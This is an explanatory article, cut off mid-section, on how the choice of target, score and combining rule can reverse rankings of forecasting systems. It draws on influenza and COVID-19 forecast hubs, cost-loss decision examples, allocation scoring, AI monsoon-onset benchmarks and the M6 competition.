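# Choosing which targets to score when evaluating AI systems that forecast or advise

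## What a forecast target is and how it can reverse a ranking

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened, usually to decide which of several forecasting systems to trust or how to improve them. These systems include neural networks that forecast the weather, statistical and machine-learning models of epidemics, and language models that people ask about coming events. The evaluator always has to choose which feature of the outcome to compare with the forecast, and that choice can reverse the ranking of the same systems on the same data.

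A target is the quantity a forecast is about, defined precisely, with its place, date, unit and data source. The horizon is the time between the forecast date and the target date (weather forecasters call it "lead time"). A point forecast gives a single number without stating uncertainty, while a probability forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes or ranges of outcomes. A score is a number an evaluator computes from a forecast and the observed outcome. The simplest is the absolute error, the distance between the two. Lower is better for this score and most others.

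A score means little without a baseline, a simple reference forecast such as "same as last week", to compare it with. Baselines can be hard to beat. FluSight, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is a forecast hub, a shared platform where many teams submit forecasts of the same targets in the same format each week. Only 6 of 23 models beat its baseline in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did the season after, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) ask authors to justify their choice of baseline and, where a published model has already beaten the simple ones, to use that model as the comparator.

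### What an evaluator fixes first

A complete forecast target has several parts. In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 new laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions in the United States for the week ending November 28, as hospitals report them to the National Healthcare Safety Network. This forecast specifies the quantity, the place, the date, the unit (a count of admissions), the data source and the form of the answer (an interval). If the CDC had used admissions per head as the unit, it would also have needed a population figure, and the CDC warns on the same page that state populations may not match the areas the hospitals serve.

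Forecasts with the same label can cover different periods. In the CDC's influenza challenges of the 2010s, a "1-week ahead" forecast was for the previous week, because the data came out late, as Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, it was for a week that had not yet ended. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* gives the example of forecasts submitted between October 6 and October 12, 2020, for which "1 week ahead" meant the deaths reported for the week ending October 17. A good one-week-ahead score in the older challenges therefore reflects an easier task.

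The data source needs a date too. *The Zoltar forecast archive* describes a storage format that records a "time-zero" for each forecast, the date from which its horizons are counted. The format can also record the date of the data version the forecast used, so that later users can retrieve the data as the forecaster had it.

Hub organisers must settle most of this in advance. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which the administrator lists the targets, horizons, locations and permitted forms of answer in a configuration file, and the hub checks each submission against it.

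The last part of a forecast target is a rule for averaging. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that FluSight asked for 23 percentiles at three horizons in 53 places in the 2024–25 season. A team that answered everything sent 3,657 numbers a week, and teams can't be ranked until someone decides how to reduce them to a single score.

### One season, three systems

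Suppose the first row of the table shows a region's weekly hospital admissions over a seven-week season, and three systems made point forecasts of them. System A predicts the right curve, but one week late. System B predicts the peak in the right week, but at half the height. System C forecasts 30 admissions every week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
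| Admissions | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| System A | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| System B | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| System C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

On mean absolute weekly error, System B ranks first and System A ranks last, behind a system that forecast the same number every week. System B's weekly errors were 5, 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 and 5, which add up to 110, or 15.7 a week. System C's errors add up to 130 and System A's to 145.

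Now take other features of the same forecasts.

| Target | Truth | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly admissions (mean absolute error) | – | 20.7 | 15.7 | 18.6 | B, C, A |
| Season total | 220 | 215 | 110 | 210 | A, C, B |
| Peak height | 80 | 80 | 40 | 30 | A, B, C |
| Peak week | 4 | 5 | 4 | none | B, A, C |

Scoring the season total exactly reverses the ranking by weekly error. A does better on peak height, and B does better on peak week. All of these rows are correct. A hospital that relied on B would have planned for 40 admissions in a week that had 80, and one that relied on A would have had the right capacity a week late. Which error is worse depends on the decision the hospital has to make.

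An accurate season total is also weak evidence of week-by-week skill. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a sum, so C comes within 10 of the true total without getting a single week right. A's forecast is late, but this barely affects its score on the total, because shifting a curve sideways hardly changes the area under it.

### Why a flat line beats a late curve

C beats A on weekly error, even though A forecasts the rise, height and fall of the epidemic and C forecasts no epidemic at all. This happens because absolute error compares each week separately and gives no credit for the right number in the wrong week. A forecasts 40 patients in week 4, when 80 arrive, and 80 in week 5, when 40 arrive, so its one-week delay produces an error of 40 in both weeks. C misses the peak by 50 but is only 10 off the week after. Over weeks 3 to 6, A's errors total 120 and C's total 80. A does better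 in the quiet weeks at either end, with errors of 25 against C's 50, but this doesn't make up the difference.

Forecasters call this the double penalty, and meteorologists have long known about it. Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy*, built a similar example for electricity, with one peak in demand over 20 time steps. A flat forecast at the average had an error of 0.82. A forecast with the right peak at slightly the wrong time had an error of 0.99, hardly better than the 1.00 for a forecast whose peak was far from the real one. Yet an operator who wanted to charge a battery before the peak could have used the slightly mistimed forecast but not the flat one.

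They propose letting the evaluator reorder the forecast values, moving each by at most a set number of steps, before computing the error. With one step allowed, the displaced forecast's error falls to 0.79, slightly below the flat line's. With three steps, it falls to 0.20, the same as for a forecast whose peak came at the right time. But someone has to choose the number of steps, and if the limit is generous, a small error may hide a large displacement.

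A little algebra shows how general the problem is. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, consider an outcome that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast that has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ.

A flat forecast has σ = 0 and an error of 1. A forecast with realistic swings has σ = 1 and an error of 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is its correlation with the truth. The flat forecast has the lower error whenever ρ is below one half. System A's correlation with the truth over the seven weeks is about 0.45, and it finishes behind C on squared error as well.

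Expected error is lowest at σ = ρ, where the forecast varies less than the real outcome by exactly the degree to which the outcome is unpredictable. This makes sense because expected squared error is lowest when the forecaster gives the mean of the possible outcomes, and the mean of many possible epidemics with peaks in different weeks is a low, broad hump. The hump is fine as a summary of uncertainty but misleading as a picture of the coming season, because no real season looks like it.

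Exaggeration, like lateness, can make an informative forecast score worse than an uninformative one. In *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022) point out that a model that always foresees a surge but exaggerates its size may have a higher mean absolute error than one that always forecasts no change.

### Quantity, formula and combination

Disputes about "the metric" tend to mix three questions: which quantity to score, which formula to score it with, and how to combine the scores. The usual metric names don't separate these questions. For example, "mean absolute error" specifies the formula (the absolute error) and how to combine the scores (the mean), but not which quantity to score.

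Changing just one part of the scoring can change how the three systems rank. If we keep the weekly admissions and the mean but divide each error by that week's true number, B still leads with an average error of 50%, but A (71%) overtakes C (88%), because a forecast of 30 in a week with 10 admissions counts as an error of 200%. If we keep the absolute error but take the median across weeks instead of the mean, B and C tie at 10, with A at 20.

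Combining targets is no more neutral than choosing one, because the choice of which targets to include largely determines the result. If the evaluator averages each system's rank over the four rows of the table above, A and B tie at 1.75. Dropping the season total makes B the winner, and dropping the peak week instead makes A the winner.

The same happens with real data. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) compared six methods on the 2013–14 influenza season in ten US regions, using eight features of the epidemic curve and six error measures. In the first region, Method 1 ranked close to last on peak height, with an average rank of 5.83 out of 6 across the error measures, but first on every measure for take-off time, the week in which cases begin to climb sharply. Method 4 did nearly the reverse, with average ranks of 1.17 for peak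 height and 5.00 for take-off time.

The choice of error formula also affected the rankings, though less. On peak height, Method 4 beat Method 6 in mean absolute percentage error but lost narrowly (0.899 to 0.896) when the divisor was the sum of forecast and outcome. The way errors were combined mattered too. Method 2 ranked fifth on peak height by the mean percentage error but second by the median. Averaging ranks over all eight features put Method 4 first in that region, but averaging again over the ten regions put Method 5 first, by 2.58 to 2.62.

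The study by Tabataba and colleagues shows that reversals between quantities occur in practice and can span many ranks, but it gives little idea of how common they are among systems that differ more. The six methods were settings of a single epidemic model, in a single season, and the researchers treat the top four as equal in the final average. The ranks also don't show how far apart the errors were.

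One solution is to keep the scores for different targets separate, or to combine them only at a late stage. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes an electricity forecasting contest whose organisers computed separate scores for the hourly load, the height of the daily peak, the hour of the peak, and the shape of the curve in the five hours around it. Competitors could therefore see if they were predicting the height of the peak well but its hour poorly.

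### From predicting to advising

All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, but advice can. *The Importance of Causality in Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes a prediction, which does not by itself affect the system it concerns, from a decision, which changes the system and may cause it to react. Suppose a system advises a hospital to postpone operations and the wards do not overflow. The advice may have prevented the overflow, or it may have been unnecessary. Scoring the advice requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Epidemic modellers have a related difficulty with "what if" projections, which Kerr and colleagues note are hard to evaluate because their assumptions are unlikely ever to hold completely.

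An evaluator first identifies the decision that the forecast will serve, which determines whether timing, size or trend matters. The remaining choices follow in roughly this order. The evaluator chooses the form of the answer and how to treat rare events, which ordinary averages tend to obscure, then picks the observations that will count as the truth, a rule for combining many scores into one ranking, and the questions to put to the systems. Evaluating advice requires additional methods. Because developers tune their systems to the scores they expect, each of these choices also affects which systems will be available to compare next time.

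## Starting from the decision the forecast will serve

One forecast may get the height of a peak right but place it a week late, while another gets the week right but predicts half the height. A hospital choosing between them needs to know how much harm each error would do. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, gave meteorologists a vocabulary for this by separating a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happens, from its value, or the benefit people gain by using it to make decisions. An evaluator can compute quality from forecasts and observations alone. Value also depends on who uses the forecast, what they can do in response, and what they would have done without it.

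Murphy warned that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that when a single measure is used to represent overall quality, value may even fall as that measure improves. The simplest decision problem in the field shows this.

### When to protect and how much to stock

Suppose a fruit grower can pay C to protect an orchard from frost for one night, and loses L if frost hits the orchard unprotected. If the probability of frost is p, the expected loss without protection is pL. Protection costs C whether or not frost comes, so the grower should protect the orchard when pL exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 10, the threshold is 10%.

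Under this cost-loss rule, the grower's decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 10%. Raising a forecast from 30% to 60% doesn't change the decision, but lowering it from 12% to 8% means the grower leaves the orchard unprotected.

Now take 20 nights with frost on 3 of them, and two systems that each give the same probability every night, one 30% and the other 9%. The 9% system is closer to the actual frequency of 15%. It also has the better (lower) Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for frost and 0 for no frost. It scores 0.131, and the 30% system scores 0.150. But a grower who follows the 9% system never protects and loses 30, while one who follows the 30% system protects every night and pays only 20.

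Many decisions are about how much to buy. Suppose a hospital pays C for each dose of a drug and loses L for each patient who goes without one. Another dose is worth buying as long as the chance that a patient will need it, multiplied by L, is more than C. The hospital should therefore buy the quantity that demand has a C/L chance of exceeding, which is the forecast's 1 − C/L quantile. If a dose costs 1 and each patient who goes without costs 10, the hospital needs the 90% quantile.

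A score based on the error of the median doesn't test this number. Suppose two systems both put the median at 100 doses, but one puts the 90% quantile at 130 and the other at 200. Their median errors are identical every week. If 180 patients need a dose, a hospital that bought 130 pays 130 for the doses and 500 for the patients who went without, 630 in all. A hospital that bought 200 pays 200. In a week with 90 patients, the larger order costs 70 more. If these were the only two kinds of week, the larger order would be cheaper on average as long as weeks with 180 patients came more often than about one week in seven.

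The hospital's costs also determine which score suits it. Compared with buying exactly the right number of doses, each surplus dose wastes 1 and each missing dose costs 9 (the loss of 10 minus the price of the dose). These penalties add up to the quantile score for the 90% level, and a forecaster minimizes its expected value by reporting the 90% quantile. Absolute error is the same kind of score with equal penalties for surplus and missing units. An evaluator who chooses it because it seems neutral is still assuming that the user loses exactly twice the price of a unit when one is missing.

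### From a loss to a score

The quantile score is one product of a general recipe set out by Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*:

1. State a loss, a number for how bad each possible action would be under each possible outcome.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected loss if the forecast is right.
3. Once the outcome is known, score the forecast by the loss that this action incurred.

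Any score built this way is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If they report something else, the evaluator derives the action from that report, and by the forecasters' own beliefs this action can't be better than the one their honest forecast would have led to.

They apply the recipe to a health agency that has K units of a resource, such as ventilators, to divide among several places. The loss is the number of patients left without one. The best division makes the probability of running out the same everywhere. Otherwise, the agency could reduce the expected shortage by moving a unit from a place less likely to run out to one more likely to. The allocation score is the shortage that results from this division, minus the part that no division could have avoided because total need exceeded K. A perfect score is 0.

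The worked example has two locations. The forecast of need at each is an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail and is determined by a single number, its scale, which equals its mean. The scales are 1 and 4. Under such a forecast, need exceeds x with probability e^(−x/scale), so if the agency allocates units in proportion to the scales, need is equally likely to exceed the allocation at both locations. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10.

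| Units available | Allocation | Total shortage | Unavoidable shortage | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With 5 units, the second location is 6 short, but total need was 11, so every division would have left a shortage of at least 6. With 10 units, the first location has one unit to spare while the second is 2 short. An agency with perfect foresight would have sent the spare unit to the second location.

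If both scales double, to 2 and 8, their ratio is still 1 to 4. The agency sends the same units to the same places, and the scores are still 0 and 1, even though the forecast of total need has risen from 5 to 10. This makes sense if the agency only has to divide a fixed stock. But an agency still deciding how much to buy would double its orders. At a cost of 1 and a loss of 10, it would order the 90% quantile of each forecast, which is about 2.3 times the scale for an exponential distribution, so its orders would rise from 2.3 and 9.2 units to 4.6 and 18.4.

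### The allocation score on COVID-19 forecasts

Gerding and colleagues tested the allocation score on forecasts that teams had sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They used forecasts of daily hospital admissions 14 days ahead, for every state and Washington DC, from 15 weeks around the first Omicron wave (November 22, 2021 to February 28, 2022). They assumed that each new patient would need one unit of some resource and that the national supply was 15,000 units. That supply would have been too small at the peak and more than enough before and after it. They compared the allocation score with the weighted interval score (WIS), a common measure of how well a set of prediction intervals fits the outcome. They also scored dividing the units by population, which needs no forecast.

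The table shows the results for some of the models. Lower is better in every column.

| | Allocation score, January 3, 2022 | WIS, January 3, 2022 | Mean allocation score, 13 weeks | Mean WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
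| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |

For January 3, 2022, near the national peak, CU-select had the best allocation score of the ten models. If an agency had followed it, 669 more patients than necessary would have gone without. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS but the third-worst allocation score, at 1,358. Its forecasts were closer to the outcome in many states, but they would have sent too many units to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which hurt its WIS, but they better captured the states' relative needs, and as in the two-location example, only the proportions mattered for the allocation.

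Over the 13 weeks for which nine models had complete forecasts, the two scores ranked the models broadly alike. The same four models led on both, and the rank correlation was 0.83. The scores therefore agree much better on a season's averages than they did in the single week of January 3, when some rankings reversed. The comparison with population is perhaps the more useful result. The only entry that beat it over the 13 weeks was COVIDhub-ensemble, which combines the individual teams' forecasts. WIS could not have provided this comparison, because it is undefined for a method that makes no forecast.

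The teams submitted 23 quantiles per forecast without knowing about the allocation score, and the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution to work out the allocations. The researchers caution that the score would have been proper if the hub had announced this procedure in advance, but is improper when applied afterward, because teams that had known about it might have done better by submitting different quantiles. The test is good evidence that the two scores can disagree about the same submissions, but it is a poor basis for judging the teams. A hub that wanted to use the score could announce it beforehand and collect the allocations directly.

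The supply of 15,000 was also hypothetical. For the January 3 forecasts, the researchers repeated the exercise with supplies from 200 to 60,000 and found the ranks fairly stable. Scores were highest when the supply was near that day's 19,581 actual admissions, because how the units are divided matters little when there are far too few or plenty for everyone. But giving every supply equal weight moved USC-SI_kJalpha from third of the ten models to seventh.

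### Choosing the event from the decision

Most users' losses are harder to write down than the loss in the allocation problem, but their decisions can still determine what to forecast. Farmers in much of India must decide when to plant as the monsoon approaches, and the crop may fail if they plant after an early burst of rain and a long dry spell follows. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, therefore scored six AI weather models and one physics-based model on their forecasts of the date when lasting rain begins locally. They defined that date as the start of the first five-day rainy period typical of the local wet season, with a further condition to screen out false starts.

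Meteorologists can also define the monsoon's onset by large-scale winds, and the models are more accurate on that definition. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors for the wind-based date were 3 to 4 days smaller than the historical average's, and most models still beat the average at 16 to 30 days. For the local rain date in the core monsoon zone, the gain was only about two days, and at 16 to 30 days most models did about as well as the historical average or worse. An evaluator who scored the wind-based date would have overestimated how far ahead most of the models could warn farmers of the rain.

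Farmers also care about false alarms and missed onsets, which the average timing error leaves out, so Masiwal and colleagues counted those too. Two versions of the FuXi model were competitive on other measures but forecast no onset in some summers. No model was consistently best across measures and regions, and with only one onset a year, the sample was too small for a definitive ranking.

A forecast's value also depends on what its users already know. Forecasts of monsoon onset are commonly compared with the historical record of onset dates, but a farmer who has seen no lasting rain by late June knows that onset is still to come. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) give an example from around 18° north in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. If the rains have not arrived by June 26, the unadjusted record gives a 9% chance of onset in the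 following week, while the same record, updated to exclude onset dates that have already passed, gives 42%. A system that forecast 42% would seem to improve greatly on the unadjusted record, but the farmer would learn nothing from it.

At longer horizons, this stronger baseline did better on some measures than one of the leading AI models, even after the researchers had calibrated that model's probabilities. The government programme that sent onset forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025 therefore blended two AI models with the updated record. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 25% better than the unadjusted record's, but only about 15% better than the updated record's.

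### Judging forecasts by how the decisions turned out

Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits can't show whether a forecast helped users who are averse to risk. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is possible may buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower expected yield. If the dry spell doesn't come, the harvest is smaller than it would have been without the forecast, even though the decision was good. Aitken and colleagues would instead measure whether farmers change their decisions, which is evidence of value only if the farmers understand the forecast correctly.

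*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest, run from March 2022 to February 2023, that scored the same teams on their forecasts and on their investment returns. Twelve times, at four-week intervals, teams forecast how 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by return over the next four weeks, giving the probability that each asset would land in each fifth of the ranking. The organisers scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories. Each team also submitted a portfolio of the same assets, and the organisers divided its return by its day-to-day variability to adjust for risk.

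The organisers found essentially no association between forecasting and investment performance. Among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark, the correlation was 0.04. Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark of equal probabilities, 47 beat the investment benchmark of equal holdings, and 11 beat both, about as many as would be expected if the two abilities were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163). The organisers also report a correlation of 0.7 among the top 20% of teams in the combined ranking, but they built that ranking by averaging each team's two ranks, and selecting teams this way distorts any correlation within the group.

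Accurate forecasts could still be useful to investors. The teams had little accuracy to exploit, because none of the 11 that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%. Teams also may not have acted on their forecasts. The 15 best investors did not put more money into the assets they had forecast well.

Luck was probably the biggest problem. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) found no sign that the teams' risk-adjusted returns differed by more than chance would produce (p = 0.926). In simulations where 163 teams chose their positions at random, the cutoff for the top 1% of scores averaged 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real contest.

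The prizes also gave teams a reason to aim for something other than good returns. Staněk shows that a team with no ability to beat the market could improve its chance of winning by adjusting its portfolio to the current ranking. A team that is behind can't overtake the leader by holding the same assets, so it benefits from holding different ones even if their expected return is no higher.

Gerding and colleagues' recipe avoids some of these problems. The evaluator derives the action from the forecast, so the user's skill and incentives do not affect the score. Luck still does, because each score depends on a single outcome. The recipe also measures what someone would have gained by following the forecast exactly, and real users may use it very differently.

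### When users differ

All this assumes that the evaluator knows the decision. Users of a public forecast face many decisions, often ones the evaluator can't anticipate. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a 30% chance of a false start to the rains may be too risky for a farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop but acceptable to one with a secure income elsewhere. Gerding and colleagues accept that there may be no single score that suits everyone, and that it may be impossible to write down a loss for officials trying to keep the public informed.

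The usual reply is to ask forecasters for probabilities, which each user can compare with their own threshold, and then to average the results over many users. Suppose every user's loss is 1 and their costs C are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user protects themselves when the forecast probability p is greater than their C.

- If the event happens, users with C above p have no protection. Each loses 1 − C more than they would have with perfect foresight, and averaging this over all users gives (1 − p)²/2.
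- If it doesn't happen, users with C below p have each wasted C, and the average is p²/2.

In both cases the average excess cost is exactly half the Brier score. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, also average over events, from light rain to heavy, which gives the skill version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a widely used score for full distributions. They conclude that this skill score is perhaps the simplest single measure of a forecasting system's overall value for decisions.

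This is a good answer to the objection that general-purpose scores have nothing to do with decisions. But an average can hide large losses for particular users. In the frost example, only growers with a cost-loss ratio between 9% and 30% would act differently under the two systems. Those below 15% do better with the 30% system, and those above 15% do better with the 9% system. The 9% system wins on average because the range from 15% to 30% is wider, but a grower with a ratio of 10% who relies on it would leave the crop unprotected and can lose it.

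Palmer and Richardson show how much the value of a real forecast can vary between users. They studied forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in summer 2014. For users with low or high cost-loss ratios, HRES, the high-resolution single-run forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF, was worse than acting on how often such rain usually falls. ECMWF's ensemble, which runs the model many times to give probabilities, had more value than HRES at every ratio. A user who saw only the average for HRES would not have known whether it was worth using for their own decision.

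The even spread of users is a strong assumption. It puts half of them at cost-loss ratios above 50%, where a precaution costs more than half as much as the damage it would prevent, and only a tenth at ratios below 10%, where a cheap precaution protects against a large loss. It also assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose. Palmer and Richardson suggest that if a perfect forecast would save the European economy €100 billion, a system with a skill of 0.2 would save €20 billion. They call the framework idealised, and the figure would hold only if Europe's users were spread in this way. Similarly, Gerding and colleagues point out that the designers of the WIS chose its usual equal weights to approximate the CRPS, without any particular public-health decision in mind.

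Under every proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, but no real system has access to them. Proper scoring rules can therefore rank real systems differently, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) stresses that the choice of rule determines when one imperfect forecast ranks above another.

An evaluator who knows something about the users can weight the average to match them. Gerding and colleagues do this in one version of their score, which averages over many possible supplies but gives most weight to those near 15,000. Later analysts can also plot the results for every kind of user instead of averaging them. An evaluator can usually choose between the two frost systems with only a rough idea of how many growers have cost-loss ratios on either side of 15% and how much those growers stand to lose.

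## Timing, size and trend in epidemic forecasts

A hospital planning beds for its worst week of influenza needs to know when that week will come and how many patients to expect, while a manager filling next week's shifts needs only next week's patient count. FluSight has collected both kinds of forecast for the same seasons, so its results can be used to see how much a ranking depends on the quantity an evaluator scores.

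### What FluSight asked for

The first challenge, in 2013–14, covered the season's onset, peak week, peak intensity and duration. A year later the CDC dropped duration and added weekly values one to four weeks ahead. Lutz and colleagues list the same seven targets for every national and regional challenge from then until 2019–20. All seven concerned the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Clinics and doctors' practices reported these visits through the surveillance network ILINet.

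The first four rows of the table follow the 2015–16 definitions in CDC's *Forecast Targets*. The last row is a later target for hospital admissions.

| Target | Definition | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Season onset | First of three consecutive weeks at or above a threshold | Vaccinating people before influenza spreads; prompting doctors to suspect it and treat early |
| Peak week | Week with the highest percentage of visits | Timing vaccination campaigns; allocating staff |
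| Peak intensity | Highest weekly percentage | Staffing and supplies for the surge |
| Weekly values | Percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead | Preparing for changes over the next month |
| Trend category | Large decrease, decrease, stable, increase or large increase in admissions per 100,000 people | Showing which way admissions are heading, and how sharply |

The onset threshold is the average percentage in non-influenza weeks of the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations. In 2015–16 it was 2.1% nationally. Suppose seven weekly values are 2.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.0, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.2. Onset is in week 5, because the fourth value falls below the threshold and ends the first run after two weeks, one short of the three required. If that value had been 2.1, onset would have been in week 2. This change of 0.1 percentage points hardly affects a score on weekly values but moves the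 true onset by three weeks.

The CDC chose these targets to suit the forecasts' intended uses, but Lutz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that quantitative data on how people used the forecasts were not yet available.

### Different leaders for different quantities

In the 2015–16 season, 11 teams submitted 14 models. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. They also gave credit for near misses, which later proved to be a flaw. They averaged the logarithms and converted the result back into a "skill" between 0 and 1, which is roughly the typical probability a model gave to what happened, so higher is better. The table shows national results for six of the models, an average of all the submitted forecasts (the ensemble), and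 a forecast based only on past seasons.

| | Onset | Peak week | Peak intensity | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Model E | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Model F | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Model G | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
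| Model L | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Historical average | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Five models led on at least one of the seven targets. Model B was best on both timing targets but only eighth of the 14 models at forecasting one week ahead. Model A was fourth on peak intensity and twelfth at one week ahead. The models also added least to the historical record on timing. Only Model B beat the historical average on onset, while nine models beat it at one week ahead. Model B used historical predictions for part of the season before switching to a machine-learning method, which may be why it did well on timing.

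McGowan and colleagues also report that 11 of the 14 models came first on at least one of 77 targets, counting the seven quantities separately for the country and its ten regions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the 77 winners had been chosen at random, all 14 models would almost certainly have won at least once. The large gaps between a single model's ranks are more informative, although they too come from one season.

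The following season, Ben-Nun, Riley and colleagues ran up to 32 versions of an epidemic model each week and chose one by judgment, as they describe in *Forecasting national and regional influenza-like illness for the USA* (2019). They finished 13th of 29 overall.

| Target, 2016–17 | Rank of 29 |
|---|---|
| Onset | 14 |
| Peak week | 5 |
| Peak intensity | 14 |
| 1 week ahead | 6 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 11 |
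| 3 weeks ahead | 9 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 16 |

The team placed fifth on peak timing in a season when the national peak came in the sixth week of the year, exactly the historical average. From eight weeks before the peak until two weeks before it, the team's forecast was within a week of the actual peak, but one week before the peak and in the peak week itself, it was off by two weeks. A team can therefore rank well on peak timing and still forecast it poorly when hospitals would most want to know whether the peak had arrived.

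Dengue forecasts show similar differences. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) compared forecasts from 16 teams for Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. Every four weeks, the teams forecast the peak week, the number of cases in that week, and the season's total. Over the first 24 weeks of the four test seasons, five different teams led in the six combinations of quantity and city. For peak week, the organisers' baseline, a simple time-series model, had the highest skill.

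The dengue project also shows the risk of comparing skill between quantities. Forecasters had to spread their probability over 52 possible peak weeks but only 11 ranges of case numbers. A forecaster who knew nothing and spread probability evenly would give the correct week a probability of 1/52 and the correct range 1/11. Johansson and colleagues attribute the lower scores on peak week mainly to this difference in the number of options, not to peak timing being harder to predict. The same caution applies to the low timing scores in FluSight.

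People may forecast some quantities better than statistical systems and others worse. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers each week to draw the rest of the influenza season's curve on a website, with 48 volunteers in 2014–15 and 23 in 2015–16. They combined the drawings into a probability forecast. On the logarithmic score, the crowd matched or beat the statistical systems on weekly values, but those systems almost always did better on peak week and peak height.

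The crowd's single best guesses were more competitive. Only one of four statistical systems beat the crowd more often than it lost when scored by absolute error on the two peak targets. The problem may have been that Farrow and colleagues inferred the crowd's uncertainty from how much the drawings differed, since volunteers who all draw the same likely curve may still be very unsure of it.

Even for a single quantity, the best-ranked method can change during the season. Tabataba and colleagues compared forecasts of the peak week and found that Methods 4 and 6 led for the first eight weeks, Method 1 led for the next seven, and Methods 1, 3 and 5 shared the lead for the following eight. Method 5 had the best average rank, but it did not lead during the first 15 weeks, when a forecast of the peak would have given the most warning.

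Overall rankings are still informative. Lutz and colleagues report that the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University had the highest overall skill in four consecutive FluSight seasons, from 2014–15 to 2017–18. A team can be consistently good without being the best at everything. These results are good evidence of how rankings behave, but the models are too old to show which methods to use now.

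### Thousands of weekly scores, 52 peaks

Peak forecasts have a more basic problem, which is that there are very few peaks. Under the rules in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, teams could submit forecasts in 27 weekly rounds, from November 19, 2025 to May 20, 2026, for the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. The scored horizons were the current week and the next three. Leaving out the national forecasts, a model that answered everything would receive

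27 rounds × 52 jurisdictions × 4 horizons = 5,616 scores

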